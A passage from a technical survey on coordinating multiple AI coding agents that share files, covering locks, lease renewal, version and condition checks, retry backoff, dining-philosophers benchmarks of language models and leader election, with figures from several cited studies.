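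A narrower approach is to lock only the operations that can collide. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (Rulestack, 2026) describes using two locks to queue only such writes on November 10, 2026, when 79 subagents (agents started by another agent) worked in one copy of a repository over about two hours. Lin notes that git and Cargo, a build tool for the Rust language, both use shared locks, so agents may have to queue even if their operator never set up a lock.

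Choosing a lease length is difficult because inference times vary. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system with a default write lease of 30 seconds. On slow cloud machines, where responses took more than 20 seconds, the lease sometimes expired before the model had finished, and the system discarded valid work. The paper offers no formula for a better length. If 5% of edits outlast the lease, a task with ten edits has about a 40% chance of losing at least one. AgentWeave, an open-source agent tool, has a five-minute limit instead, according to its *File Locking* documentation, so a crash can block other agents for that long.

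Renewal makes this choice easier. The program that runs the model can extend a 30-second lease every ten seconds, so the lease survives a ten-minute inference step but still expires within 30 seconds of a crash. However, automatic renewal only shows that the program is running. An agent stuck repeating the same tool call could keep its lock indefinitely, so the total holding time should also be limited. Fencing tokens are still necessary, because a network fault can block a renewal.

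Agents that need several locks should take them in a fixed order to prevent deadlock, in which a circle of agents each wait for a lock the next one holds. Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues number each tool that needs a lock, and every task takes its locks in ascending order. Each waiting agent is then waiting for a higher-numbered lock than any it holds, so a circle is impossible because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way around. *DPBench* (2026), a test of deadlock among language-model agents, also lists a fixed order as sufficient to prevent it.

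This rule doesn't stop two readers from deadlocking over one document, because there is only one lock to put in order. OptiMA avoids that case by having no shared locks. The rule also works best when agents know in advance what they will need, which is possible in OptiMA because its tasks follow templates. An agent exploring a repository may hold lock 7 and then discover that it needs lock 3. It has to release lock 7, take both in the right order, and read everything again in case another agent has changed it.

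### What a lock does to a revert war

Locks can prevent conflicts caused by bad timing. In the halving example, if agents with one-off tasks each take exclusive locks on both numbers before starting, they have to run one after the other and finish after two writes.

In the timeout example, locks only make A and B take turns reverting each other, and fencing tokens don't stop them either. A's first write carries token 1 and B's reversal carries token 2. After ten hours, the lock service has issued token 60, and the store has accepted every write because each came from the current lock holder.

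If A never released the lock, the exchange would stop, but B would starve, and A's value would remain only because A happened to run first.

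## Refusing writes based on outdated readings

Unlike a lock, which makes agents wait in case a conflict occurs, a version check lets them all keep working and happens only when one of them tries to write. If something that agent read has since changed, the store refuses the write, and the agent has to read again.

### How a version check works

1. The store keeps a version number for each file and raises it by one whenever it accepts a write to that file.
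2. An agent reads a file and receives the text together with its version number.
3. The agent works out an edit. It holds no lock, so other agents can go on reading and writing.
4. The agent sends the edit along with the version number it read.
5. If that number is still current, the store accepts the edit. Otherwise it refuses.

The store must compare the numbers and make the change in a single step, or another write could slip in between.

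In the earlier example, agent A is writing `main.py`, which calls a function in `helpers.py`, and agent B renames that function.

| Time | What happens | Version of `helpers.py` | Version of `main.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A reads both files | 4 | 7 |
| 09:01 | B reads `helpers.py` | 4 | 7 |
| 09:03 | B renames the function, and the store accepts | 5 | 7 |
| 09:05 | A sends an edit to `main.py` that uses the old name | 5 | 7 |

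If the store checks only the file that A is writing, it accepts the edit because `main.py` is still at version 7, and the program breaks. If it checks everything A has read, it refuses the edit because `helpers.py` has moved from version 4 to 5. A then reads the new name and corrects its edit.

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, set out this approach for databases. They called it optimistic because it relies on the hope that conflicts will be rare. A transaction first reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The database then checks the transaction and, if it passes, publishes the copies. In the simplest version, a transaction T passes if

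Wₜ ∩ R = ∅ for every transaction t that finished writing after T started,

where Wₜ is the set of items t wrote and R is the set of items T read. If T fails, the database discards its changes and T starts again.

Kung and Robinson calculated that two simultaneous insertions into a large database index would conflict less than 0.07% of the time, but the rough estimate given earlier for an agent relying on twenty files was 63%. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary tasks with optimistic checks, agent B began by listing the whole cluster. Each of agent A's three repairs therefore changed something B had read, and B had to start over.

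Kung and Robinson treat returning an answer as equivalent to writing, so they require even read-only transactions to pass the check. The snapshot isolation in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* lacked this rule, which is why a few stale reads remained.

### STORM: checking every file an agent has read

Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of worktrees came up earlier, built a system called STORM for agents that share one folder. A manager agent divides the work into tasks with separate sets of files and gives each task to an "engineer" agent. The engineers can still read and edit files outside their own set. Their file-editing tool records each file that engineer i has read, with the version it saw. If Sᵢ is that record, a write is valid only when

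v_seen(g) = v_current(g) for every file g in Sᵢ.

This is essentially Kung and Robinson's test expressed in version numbers, but STORM applies it to each write instead of a whole task. A refused engineer loses only one edit, not all its work as a restarted transaction would. The guarantee is weaker, because only individual edits are sure to be based on current files. A task made up of many edits may not fit any serial order, since other engineers can build on its early edits before it makes the later ones.

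When STORM refuses a write, it returns:

- the current text of the file the engineer tried to change;
- the differences since the engineer last read that file, if it has changed;
- a list of the other files that have changed since the engineer read them, with their old and new versions.

The refused engineer also gets a short reservation on the file it was trying to write. Liu and colleagues added this to stop two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's edits. They did not report testing it separately, so how much it helps is unknown. The reservation covers only the file being written, so the store will also refuse the retry if another engineer changes a file the edit depends on.

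Kung and Robinson proposed a more drastic remedy for the same problem. If a transaction kept failing, the database would rerun it while blocking all other writes, which guaranteed that it finished. That is reasonable for a transaction lasting milliseconds, but an agent could block everyone else's writes for minutes or hours.

STORM's engineers also write a one-line comment above each block they add or change, giving their name and intent, such as "engineer_1: validate numeric inputs before summing". Other engineers must preserve the comment and the block below it unless their own task explicitly requires a change.

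Liu and colleagues tested STORM with up to four engineers on the 16 Python libraries in Commit0-Lite. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Several agents in separate worktrees | 63.8 | 57.4 | 44.0 |
| STORM | 82.5 | 70.5 | 63.2 |

STORM beat worktrees with all three models but beat a single agent only with Sonnet. It came first with all three when every test counted equally, which gives libraries with thousands of tests the most weight. It also came first with all three on PaperBench, though its lead over worktrees with Sonnet was only 1.4 points.

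The Sonnet runs on Commit0-Lite cost about $292 with STORM, $212 with worktrees and $66 with a single agent. Scores also varied widely between libraries. On imapclient, STORM raised the score from 9.7 to 89.1, but on chardet it scored 22.1 while a single agent scored 99.7.

With Sonnet, STORM scored 70.9 without the notes, so they accounted for 11.6 points of its 18.7-point lead over worktrees. Part of this benefit may come from the rule about preserving other engineers' blocks. An agent that follows this rule has a larger acceptable set because it leaves alone code it might otherwise have rewritten.

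Checking whole files causes some unnecessary refusals. Two engineers who edit different functions in the same file will block each other, and a file that many parts of the program share can become a bottleneck. STORM also can't refuse changes that an engineer makes from the command line, though it can detect them afterwards.

A write can pass the check and still be wrong. In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, engineers had worked outside their assigned files, and several tasks had made accepted edits to the same file. Those edits were based on current text but may have been incompatible with each other. The tasks in these experiments were parts of one program with one set of tests, so the results don't show how STORM would handle agents with incompatible goals.

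### What the store should check

A system that checks only the file being written misses outdated information from other files, as in the renamed function example. Checking everything the agent has read catches this, but it also means refusing writes because of changes that don't matter. A third option is to check the condition that the agent's decision depends on.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The record may change while the agent waits for approval.

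| Change | Version check | Is the refund still justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refuses | Yes |
| The limit falls to £90 | Refuses | Yes |
| The limit falls to £50 | Refuses | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | Refuses | No |

The software stores the conditions each pending action depends on in a form that ordinary code can test, such as "the amount is within the limit" and "nobody has refunded this order". When the record changes, the software retests only the conditions that the change could affect.

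The team ran 15 such cases a total of 210,000 times. In 84,000 of these runs, the change was harmless. A rule that made the agent replan after any version change discarded all 84,000 plans. Testing the conditions discarded none of them and let no invalid action through. But the researchers used the same rules to write the conditions and to define the right answers, so this result mainly shows that the software worked as designed. When they deleted the link between a crucial fact and the action that depended on it in 10% of unsafe cases, about 10% of the unsafe actions went ahead.

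Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on a real database. They tested them on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. Just before each write, another program made a change that was either harmful or harmless to the operation. All the checks in the table stopped every write that was unsafe under the conditions the researchers had declared.

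| What the database checks | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Attempts that ended safely and successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record has a new version | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the declared conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% depends on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose. A version check refuses a write after any change to the record, even a harmless one, and 80% of their harmless changes were to the record itself. The other 20% affected only monitoring data stored elsewhere. In practice, the share of unnecessary refusals will depend on how often other agents make harmless edits to the same record. In a separate test, 16 programs made changes, 70% of which were harmless. The condition check completed 77.8% of attempts safely, compared with 33.5% for the version check.

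Condition checks miss hazards that nobody declared. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval or a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check caught none of them. The version check caught the three that changed the record but missed the two that changed a different table.

Adding the missing condition may not be enough if it depends on data in another table. In the case of the file that another job had started to use, the researchers made the deletion check for any such use first. The check worked if the other job had already registered its use, but failed if the registration and the deletion overlapped. When both operations had to take the same lock first, the deletion was safe in all 100 overlapping trials.

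One way to combine these approaches is to recheck the write when the record has a new version. If tested conditions cover the changed part of the record, ordinary code can decide whether the write may proceed. If they don't, the agent can judge whether the change matters. In the coordination protocol that Lyu and colleagues tested on the canary tasks, the model misjudged this in 5% of trials, so refusing is safer for actions that no one can undo.

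### Where the version number comes from

Zheng and colleagues also found that a version check is unreliable if the model has to supply the version number. Three small models each proposed an action and stated which version they had read. Unsafe writes resulted from 4.9% of all decisions when the database relied on the models' numbers, and from none when the software used the version it had recorded during the read.

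The failures came from models that misreported the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen. Suppose a model reads version 17 but reports 18. If another program then makes a harmful change, the record moves to version 18, and the database accepts the model's outdated write because the numbers match. The tool that carries out the write, rather than the model, should therefore attach the version number.

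The check is also useless if software updates the version number without making the model reconsider its edit. Khan tested this with a program that detected when an agent was relying on shared text and fetched the latest version for it. The server then treated the agent's reading as current, although the agent had not regenerated its edit. The results were as corrupted as with no check. After a refusal, the tool must put the new text into the agent's context and have the agent produce a new edit, rather than resend the old one with a higher number.

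The information an agent receives with a refusal also matters. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after 1,839 refusals in which no retry would have been safe.

| Explanation | Agents that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a copy of the data that may be outdated | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
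| Which condition failed, and the value that the software found | 1.6% |

The database would have refused these retries too, but each one wastes an inference step. STORM's refusal message is closest to the second row. It can show what changed but not which condition failed, because STORM only compares versions.

### Reconstructing what an agent has read

A store can check whether an agent's readings are outdated only if it has a record of them. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that builds this record without any help from the agents. Agents request each piece of shared text from the server, which logs the name and version of what it sends to each agent. When an agent submits a change, the server refuses it if any version logged for that agent is no longer current.

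In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Two of them read a description of the database that says PostgreSQL, and a third then switches it to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would submit a migration script and tests for the wrong database. The server refuses both until those two agents have read the new description.

Khan tested the server on four agents that planned a data pipeline together, each writing its own part and reading the others'. Without the check, 590 of 639 accepted changes relied on an outdated version of another part. With the check, none of 638 did, but the server refused about 15 changes for every 16 it accepted. These figures don't measure the quality of the plans. In another experiment where agents wrote separate parts, a language model judged the results coherent in all 600 trials, with or without the check.

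Agents often rely on text already in their context without requesting it again, so the requests logged in a single step don't show everything the agent used. Khan found that only 26.1% of the references to shared text in individual steps were to text the agent had requested in that step. Most of the rest was logged when the agent requested it earlier, and the log for a whole session contained 99.8% of what the agents said they had used.

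Those self-reports are unreliable. A language model judged that 32% of the claimed uses were not real, and a human reviewer put the figure at 49%. Khan therefore puts the log's true coverage below 70%, which seems too low. If the log contains almost everything on an agent's list, it also contains almost everything on the list that the agent really used. The larger uncertainty is how much the agents used but didn't list, which the 99.8% figure doesn't measure.

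The log also misses anything an agent reads by another route, such as a second server. S-Bus also doesn't detect when a new item would have changed the result of an earlier search, so it would have missed agent A's outdated list of services in the canary example. To catch this, the store must give the list its own version number and increase that number whenever a service appears or disappears.

### Accepted writes and finished work

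A version number rises only when the store accepts a write. If the store refuses writes only because a version number has changed, every refusal means that another write succeeded after the refused agent's reading. With n agents that each attempt one write at a time, an accepted write can cause at most n − 1 refusals, if every refused agent rereads everything before retrying. The agents can't all keep blocking one another, as they can in a deadlock.

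This is enough for the halving example if both agents have one-off tasks and the store checks everything they read. Suppose x and y both start at 64. A sets x to 32, and the store then refuses B's write of 32 to y because x has changed since B read it. B reads x again and sets y to 16, the same result as running A and then B. If the store checked only the number being written, it would accept both writes and leave x and y at 32, which can't happen when the agents run one after the other in either order.

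The guarantee doesn't ensure that every agent gets a turn, so a slow agent can still starve. It also covers only individual writes, not whole tasks. If each accepted write forces any agent that had read the old text to restart its entire task, A's write could make B restart, and B's next write could make A restart before either has finished. Lyu and colleagues noted that the optimistic method they tested could livelock, so they applied their limit on restarts to it too.

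Refusing outdated edits may make the resulting text worse, even when more of the agents' edits survive. Khan had four agents edit a shared text, such as an investment plan or a patient record. In half of the 180 trials, the server refused outdated edits and the agents tried again, and 53.4% of the intended edits survived. In the other half, the last writer overwrote the others, and 25% survived. A language model found contradictions in all 90 texts written with the check and in 77 of the 90 (85.6%) written without it.

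Khan attributes the difference to retries preserving contradictory edits. If one agent set the share of equities at 65% and the next set it at 60%, the text would end up with both figures. Overwriting removed some of these contradictions by discarding most of the work. Nobody had compared the model's judgments with human judgments for this task, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they all write to the same text.

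Refusing outdated writes may not stop a revert war. In the timeout example, each of the sixty edits is based on a current reading, so the store accepts them all. If the two agents' edits overlapped, the store would refuse one, but the agent that made it would then read the other's new value and replace it.

Checking conditions instead of versions doesn't help if the conditions only cover the agent's own decision. B writes because the timeout exceeds 30 seconds, and this is true every time it writes. To refuse B's edit, the store would also have to test A's condition, as the merge check described earlier does. STORM's notes wouldn't stop B either, because B's task explicitly requires the change, but B could at least learn why the value keeps returning if it read a note that the payment tests need 60 seconds.

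Kung and Robinson did not design their method to solve this problem. They assume that each transaction, run alone, leaves the data in a state that meets all the requirements, so any run that matches a serial order does too. That assumption fails here because every edit by A or B leaves at least one requirement unmet.

The number of accepted writes is therefore a poor measure of progress. A better measure is how many of the agents' conditions hold after each write. In the timeout example, the number of accepted writes rises to sixty, but only one of the two conditions holds at any time.

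## Retries, exponential backoff and random delays

An agent may have to retry when a store refuses its write or another agent holds the lock it needs. If several agents retry immediately or after the same delay, they may collide again. Backoff means waiting before retrying, usually for a random time that tends to get longer after each failure.

### Why identical agents keep colliding

In the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about shared resources, several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. Suppose each picks up the left fork and, if the right fork is taken, puts the left one down and starts again. If they all act in step, each finds the right fork taken every time, so they repeat these steps forever without eating, which is a livelock.

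*On the Advantages of Free Choice* (Lehmann and Rabin, 1981) proves that no deterministic rule solves the dining philosophers problem if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, and have no central coordinator or direct communication. In the proof, each philosopher takes one step in turn, round after round. Because they all start in the same state, they are all in the same state at the end of every round. One philosopher could then be eating at the end of a round only if all of them were, which is impossible because neighbours share a fork.

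Lehmann and Rabin broke the symmetry between the dining philosophers by having each one choose at random which fork to pick up first, and put it down again if the other is taken. With this rule, the probability that they remain stuck forever is zero, even if an adversary who knows all their past choices decides who moves next. But an individual philosopher can still starve while others eat.

### How Ethernet spaces out retries

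Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, described a network in which many computers shared one cable. If two of them transmitted at once, the signals interfered and neither message got through. Each computer therefore followed these steps:

1. Listen to the cable, and wait while another computer is transmitting.
2. Start transmitting, but stop on detecting interference.
3. After a collision, wait for a random time and try again.
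4. Double the average wait after each further collision.

The random wait spreads out the computers' retries, and the doubling adapts the wait to how busy the cable is. Because the number of competing computers is unknown, each one starts with a short delay and lengthens it only if collisions continue.

Messages can still collide when computers listen before transmitting. Metcalfe and Boggs noted that computers waiting for a message to end would all start transmitting as soon as it did. Agents waiting for another agent to finish with a file can collide in the same way, so each should wait a random time after the file becomes free.

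Ethernet measures delays in slots. A slot is the longest time a computer can take to detect a collision, which was 16 microseconds in Metcalfe and Boggs's calculations. Suppose Q computers always have something to send, and each transmits in a given slot with probability 1/Q. The chance that exactly one transmits, and therefore succeeds, is

A = (1 − 1/Q)^(Q−1).

If each of N computers transmits in a given slot with probability 1/N, the chance that exactly one does so is 50% for two computers and falls towards 37% as N grows. A message of about 4,000 bits lasted around 85 slots, so a few wasted slots hardly mattered, and the cable carried useful data 98% of the time even with 256 computers competing. If each message had lasted only one slot, the cable would have carried useful data about 37% of the time.

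Agents are often closer to the second case, because an agent may not learn of a conflict until it tries to write, after the model has generated the whole edit. A version check reduces the waste, since at least one of the overlapping edits succeeds. The software can reduce it further by interrupting the model as soon as another agent changes something the edit depends on.

### What random delays cost agents

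Suppose an edit takes D minutes, and two agents each wait for a random time between 0 and W minutes before starting. Their edits overlap if the starting times are less than D minutes apart. If W is at least D, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − D/W)².

For edits that take six minutes, this gives:

| Longest delay | Chance of overlap | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 75% | 6 minutes |
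| 24 minutes | 44% | 12 minutes |
| 48 minutes | 23% | 24 minutes |
| 96 minutes | 12% | 48 minutes |

If both agents start again after each overlap and double their maximum delay each time, starting from 12 minutes, the chance that their first three attempts all overlap is about 8%. If they keep the maximum at 12 minutes, the chance is 42%.

A queue would be much faster than random delays. One agent would start immediately and the other would wait six minutes, and they could not overlap. Random delays suit Ethernet because they last microseconds and need no coordinator. Agents that already share a store or an editing tool can usually use it to form a queue.

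Larger groups need even longer random delays. If n agents each make an edit of length D after a random delay of up to W, the probability that no two edits overlap is (1 − (n − 1)D/W)ⁿ, provided W is at least (n − 1)D. For five agents with six-minute edits and a longest delay of 48 minutes, that probability is only about 3%. Reducing the chance of any overlap to 23% would require a longest delay of almost eight hours, while a queue would finish all five edits in half an hour.

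Doubling can also make one agent wait far longer than the others. A Xerox report, *Packet-Voice Communication on an Ethernet Local Computer Network*, notes that a message can face an arbitrarily long delay even when the network is not heavily loaded. Ethernet also resets the delay to its shortest value for each new message. If agents follow the same rule, one that has just finished an edit may compete for its next edit with an average delay of one minute, while an agent that has failed four times waits an average of 16 minutes. A maximum delay limits this disadvantage, as does giving priority to agents that have already lost several times.

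### Deciding who gives way

Programs that run several threads at once have a similar problem when the threads share memory. Some use transactions, as databases do, and a contention manager decides what happens when one transaction needs an object that another is using. It can make the first transaction wait, or abort the second and let it restart.

Scherer and Scott (2005), in *Advanced Contention Management for Dynamic Software Transactional Memory*, explain why a contention manager needs to abort conflicting transactions sometimes but not always. If it never aborts them, two transactions can wait for each other forever. If it always aborts them, two transactions can livelock by repeatedly restarting, meeting at the same step and aborting each other.

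They describe several compromises:

- **Polite** waits for a random time that doubles on average after each conflict. After at most 22 rounds, it aborts the other transaction.
- **Karma** counts the objects each transaction has opened, as a rough measure of the work it would lose. A transaction that has done less work waits, but after enough attempts it may abort the other. It keeps its count if it is aborted itself, which improves its chances next time.
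- **Polka** combines Karma's count with Polite's growing random delays, because neither performed reasonably on all of the researchers' tests.

Guerraoui, Herlihy and Pochon, in *Polymorphic Contention Management*, report that no single policy seems to be best for every program.

Randomness doesn't help if it is in the wrong place. Scherer and Scott (2005), in *Randomization in STM Contention Management*, tested versions of the Karma contention manager that randomised the length of the wait, the decision to abort, the priority gained for each object, or some combination of these. One of their six tests was designed to provoke livelock. Some transactions increased 256 counters from first to last, while others decreased them from last to first. If one of each kind started together, they would meet after doing similar amounts of work, so they were likely to abort each other.

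Randomising the decision to abort worked best in that test, but randomising the wait had no inherent benefit in Scherer and Scott's experiments. They suggest this is because, when only two transactions conflict, one already continues while the other waits, so there is no tie for a random delay to break.

The same reasoning applies to a version check. If two agents' edits overlap, the store accepts one and refuses the other. The refused agent should reread and retry immediately, because the other agent has already finished. Delays are more useful when the store refuses several agents at once. If ten agents keep retrying together and the store accepts one edit each time, it refuses 45 edits before all ten succeed.

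Karma's rule for choosing which side gives way also seems well suited to agents, since restarting an agent after two hours wastes much more work than restarting one that has just begun. A coordinator could measure each agent's work by the number of tokens it has used, and keep that count across restarts so that the same agent doesn't keep losing.

### How language models handle the dining philosophers

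*DPBench* tests whether copies of one language model can share forks. Five copies sit around the table, and at each of up to 30 steps, all of them simultaneously choose to take their left fork, take their right fork, release their forks, or wait. A copy that holds two forks eats and then releases them automatically. A run counts as deadlocked if all the forks are taken and no copy has two, or if time runs out before every copy has eaten a target number of meals.

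| Player | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of legal moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |

All five models, which date from 2025, deadlocked more often than random play, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. But random play wasted many moves and produced 0.30 meals per step, compared with about 0.45 each for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

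The researchers then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most:

| Change | Deadlocked | 95% confidence interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |
| Prompt to sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a fixed pick-up order | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.733 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.585 |
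| One round of discussion before each move | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of discussion | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.557 |

Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers were told to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This produced more than twice as many meals as varying the timing, though the meals were less evenly distributed. The difference in meals is further evidence that delays are an inefficient way to break a tie.

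One round of discussion probably fails because the agents see each other's plans and then all adjust at once, without knowing how the others will adjust, like people who keep blocking each other in a corridor. With three rounds, they can keep revising until their plans fit together, but this took four to five times as many model calls.

The remedies that worked have little statistical support, since the researchers tried each in only 20 runs and on a single model. They tried one round of discussion on all five models, and Llama 4 Maverick still deadlocked in 93.3% of runs. Deadlock also fell from 90% to 10% when the group grew from five agents to ten. This is unlikely to carry over to agents editing one file, because each extra agent there only adds competition, while a larger table also has more forks and more ways to avoid getting stuck.

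Too much waiting can also stop progress. When the philosophers moved one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of runs. In those deadlocked runs, Claude chose to wait on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini. Telling such a model to be patient could make deadlock more likely.

In June 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari, who created DPBench, tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. They ran 30 episodes of five rounds for each model, with five copies of the model moving one at a time in an order that the software shuffled each round.

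| Model | Deadlocked | Meals per philosopher per round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 0.076 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 0.057 |

These rates are not comparable with DPBench's, because the agents take turns, the episodes are shorter and the rules differ. But they show that random turns alone don't prevent deadlock. If every philosopher picks up one fork and keeps it, the order of their moves no longer matters. An agent that backs off must therefore also release whatever it holds.

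Mistral-Small rarely deadlocked but never ate. Its average reward was still 0.827, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.7's 0.866, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock. Agents that wait forever also avoid collisions, so a test of backoff should measure finished work as well.

### Who should draw the delay

The DPBench prompt left the timing to the model by telling it to "sometimes" wait one or two turns. This worked in 20 runs, but DPBench doesn't report how random the waits were or compare them with random delays generated by a program.

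Copies of one model can make very similar choices. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch the same name, so two agents picked at random would have had at least a 35% chance of matching. If a program chose each agent's delay at random from ten equally likely values, two agents would match only 10% of the time. DPBench's fixed-order prompt also produced the same number of meals in all 20 runs. Repeatable behaviour is useful when agents follow a fixed order, but a disadvantage when they need to behave differently.

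The program that runs the agent should draw the random delay, because it can do so without a model call and can refuse any write before the delay ends. Metcalfe and Boggs noted that a computer could take over the Ethernet cable by not lengthening its delays as traffic increased, so they had low-level software prohibit this. An agent might similarly skip a delay to finish its task sooner if only its prompt required the delay. Each copy of the program also needs a different random seed, because copies that start from the same seed will draw identical delays.

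### How many tries to allow

A system that retries also needs a limit on attempts. S-Bus, the server that checks everything an agent has read, allows five by default. Khan calculates the chance of succeeding within K tries as 1 − cᴷ, where c is the share of attempts that the server refuses. Khan measured c for groups of agents writing to one shared item, which gives:

| Agents | Attempts refused | Chance of success within five tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
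|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.0% | 88% | 7 |
| 8 | 78.8% | 70% | 13 |
| 16 | 85.6% | 54% | 20 |

For 16 agents, Khan's paper gives a probability of 47% for five tries and 19 as the number of tries needed to reach 95%, but these figures don't follow from the formula. The formula gives 1 − 0.856⁵ = 54% for five tries and 94.8% for 19.

If agents could retry indefinitely, each accepted write would take about seven attempts on average at that conflict rate. Repeating a write takes a database little computation, but an agent may have to generate the edit again each time.

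The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of failing, regardless of what happened before. This is doubtful for agents. When one write causes the store to refuse several others, the refused agents may all retry at about the same time and collide again. Slower agents are also more likely to fail, because other agents have more time to change the data between a slow agent's read and its write. Suppose half the agents fail 75% of the time and the other half 96.2%, so that the average is still 85.6%. Within 20 tries, almost all of the first half succeed, but only 54% of the second half do. The overall success rate is then 77% instead of 95%.

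Khan acknowledges that real conflicts come in bursts and suggests at least doubling the number of tries when they do. Khan also reports a contention test whose results came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's predictions, but did not measure how bursts affect the formula's accuracy.

Reducing the conflict rate is more effective than allowing more tries. If delays halved the rate from 85.6% to 42.8%, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 98.6% of the time. Khan recommends exponential backoff only after an agent has used up its tries, but starting it earlier would probably prevent many of the failures. A brief reservation for the refused agent, as in STORM, can achieve a similar result without relying on chance.

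### What delays do to a revert war

Like locks, random delays can resolve only conflicts caused by bad timing. Ordinary backoff wouldn't even slow the reverts in the timeout example, because it lengthens the delay only after a failed write and the store accepts every write. To slow the reverts, the software has to lengthen the delay after each one.

Suppose the agents must wait one minute before the first revert of the setting, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. The kth revert happens after 2ᵏ − 1 minutes, so the agents make 10 reverts in the first day and 15 in the first 30 days. On their original schedule, they would make 144 edits every day. If each edit restarted a live service, the delays would prevent most of the disruption and give someone time to intervene.

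The dispute would remain. The tenth revert happens after about 17 hours and the next one 17 hours later, with one agent's condition unmet throughout. Slower reverts are also easier to miss, as with the Wikipedia bots that reverted each other every month or two.

Long delays can hold up useful changes too. Suppose the tenth revert leaves the timeout at 30, and a manager then changes the policy to allow 60. Agent A could now end the dispute with one edit, but might have to wait 17 hours to make it. The software should therefore reset the delay when someone changes an agent's instructions.

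Internet routers have used a similar method called route-flap damping. A router adds to a route's penalty each time the route changes, and the penalty decays over time. If the penalty rises above one threshold, the router ignores the route until the penalty falls below a lower one.

In the timeout example, each revert might add one point to a total that halves every hour. If the software blocked writes above three points and allowed them again at one, it would stop the agents at the fourth revert for about 106 minutes. They would then make about three more reverts before the next block. Over a full day they would make a little over 30 reverts, so the exchange would continue in the "slow motion" that Griffin and colleagues described.

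Damping can also delay routes that would otherwise settle. After a single link fails, neighbouring networks may try several alternatives before finding one that works. Each attempt can count as another change and add to the penalty, so a router may keep ignoring a usable route after the networks have stopped changing it. Similarly, when a reviewer agent and a writer agent are converging on an acceptable text, a penalty for every revert could block the edit that would have settled it.

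## Fixing an order or appointing a leader

Agents don't need random delays if who goes first is already decided, as with the fixed pick-up order in *DPBench*. Software can number the agents before they start, or a leader can decide the order as they work. A leader is the one agent or program whose decisions about order or content the others accept.

### Choosing a leader

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors in a network can't always choose a leader. As with the dining philosophers, identical copies of a deterministic program that act in step remain in the same state. In a ring, exchanging messages doesn't help because every copy receives the same ones, so if one declares itself the leader, all of them do. To choose a single leader, the copies need either different identities or random choices.

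Raft, a protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, uses random timeouts and numbered terms to choose a leader among servers that may crash:

1. The leader regularly sends every other server a short message to show that it is running.
2. A server that hears nothing for a random time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, starts a new term. It raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
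3. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term. A candidate becomes leader if more than half of all the servers vote for it.
4. If nobody gets a majority, the servers wait for new random times and start another term.

Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server votes only once per term, so no term can have two leaders. Servers also reject messages from earlier terms, much as a store rejects an old fencing token, so a former leader that resumes after a long pause can't control the others.

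The timeouts have to vary by much more than the time a message takes to arrive. If the leader of five servers crashes, four are left to replace it. If messages take 10 milliseconds and timeouts vary over a range of 150 milliseconds, the chance that one of the four times out at least 10 milliseconds before the others is (1 − 10/150)⁴, or 76%. If language models handled the messages and took a minute to respond, the timeouts would have to vary over 15 minutes to give the same chance.

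An ordinary program can usually appoint a leader for agents in milliseconds. The software that starts the agents can number them and put the agent with the lowest number in charge. If they run on separate machines, the program that runs each agent can try to create a record called "leader" in a shared database. The database accepts only the first such record, and the agent whose program created it becomes the leader. Operators need Raft only to keep the database running when a machine fails, and some databases already include it.

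### Elections among language models

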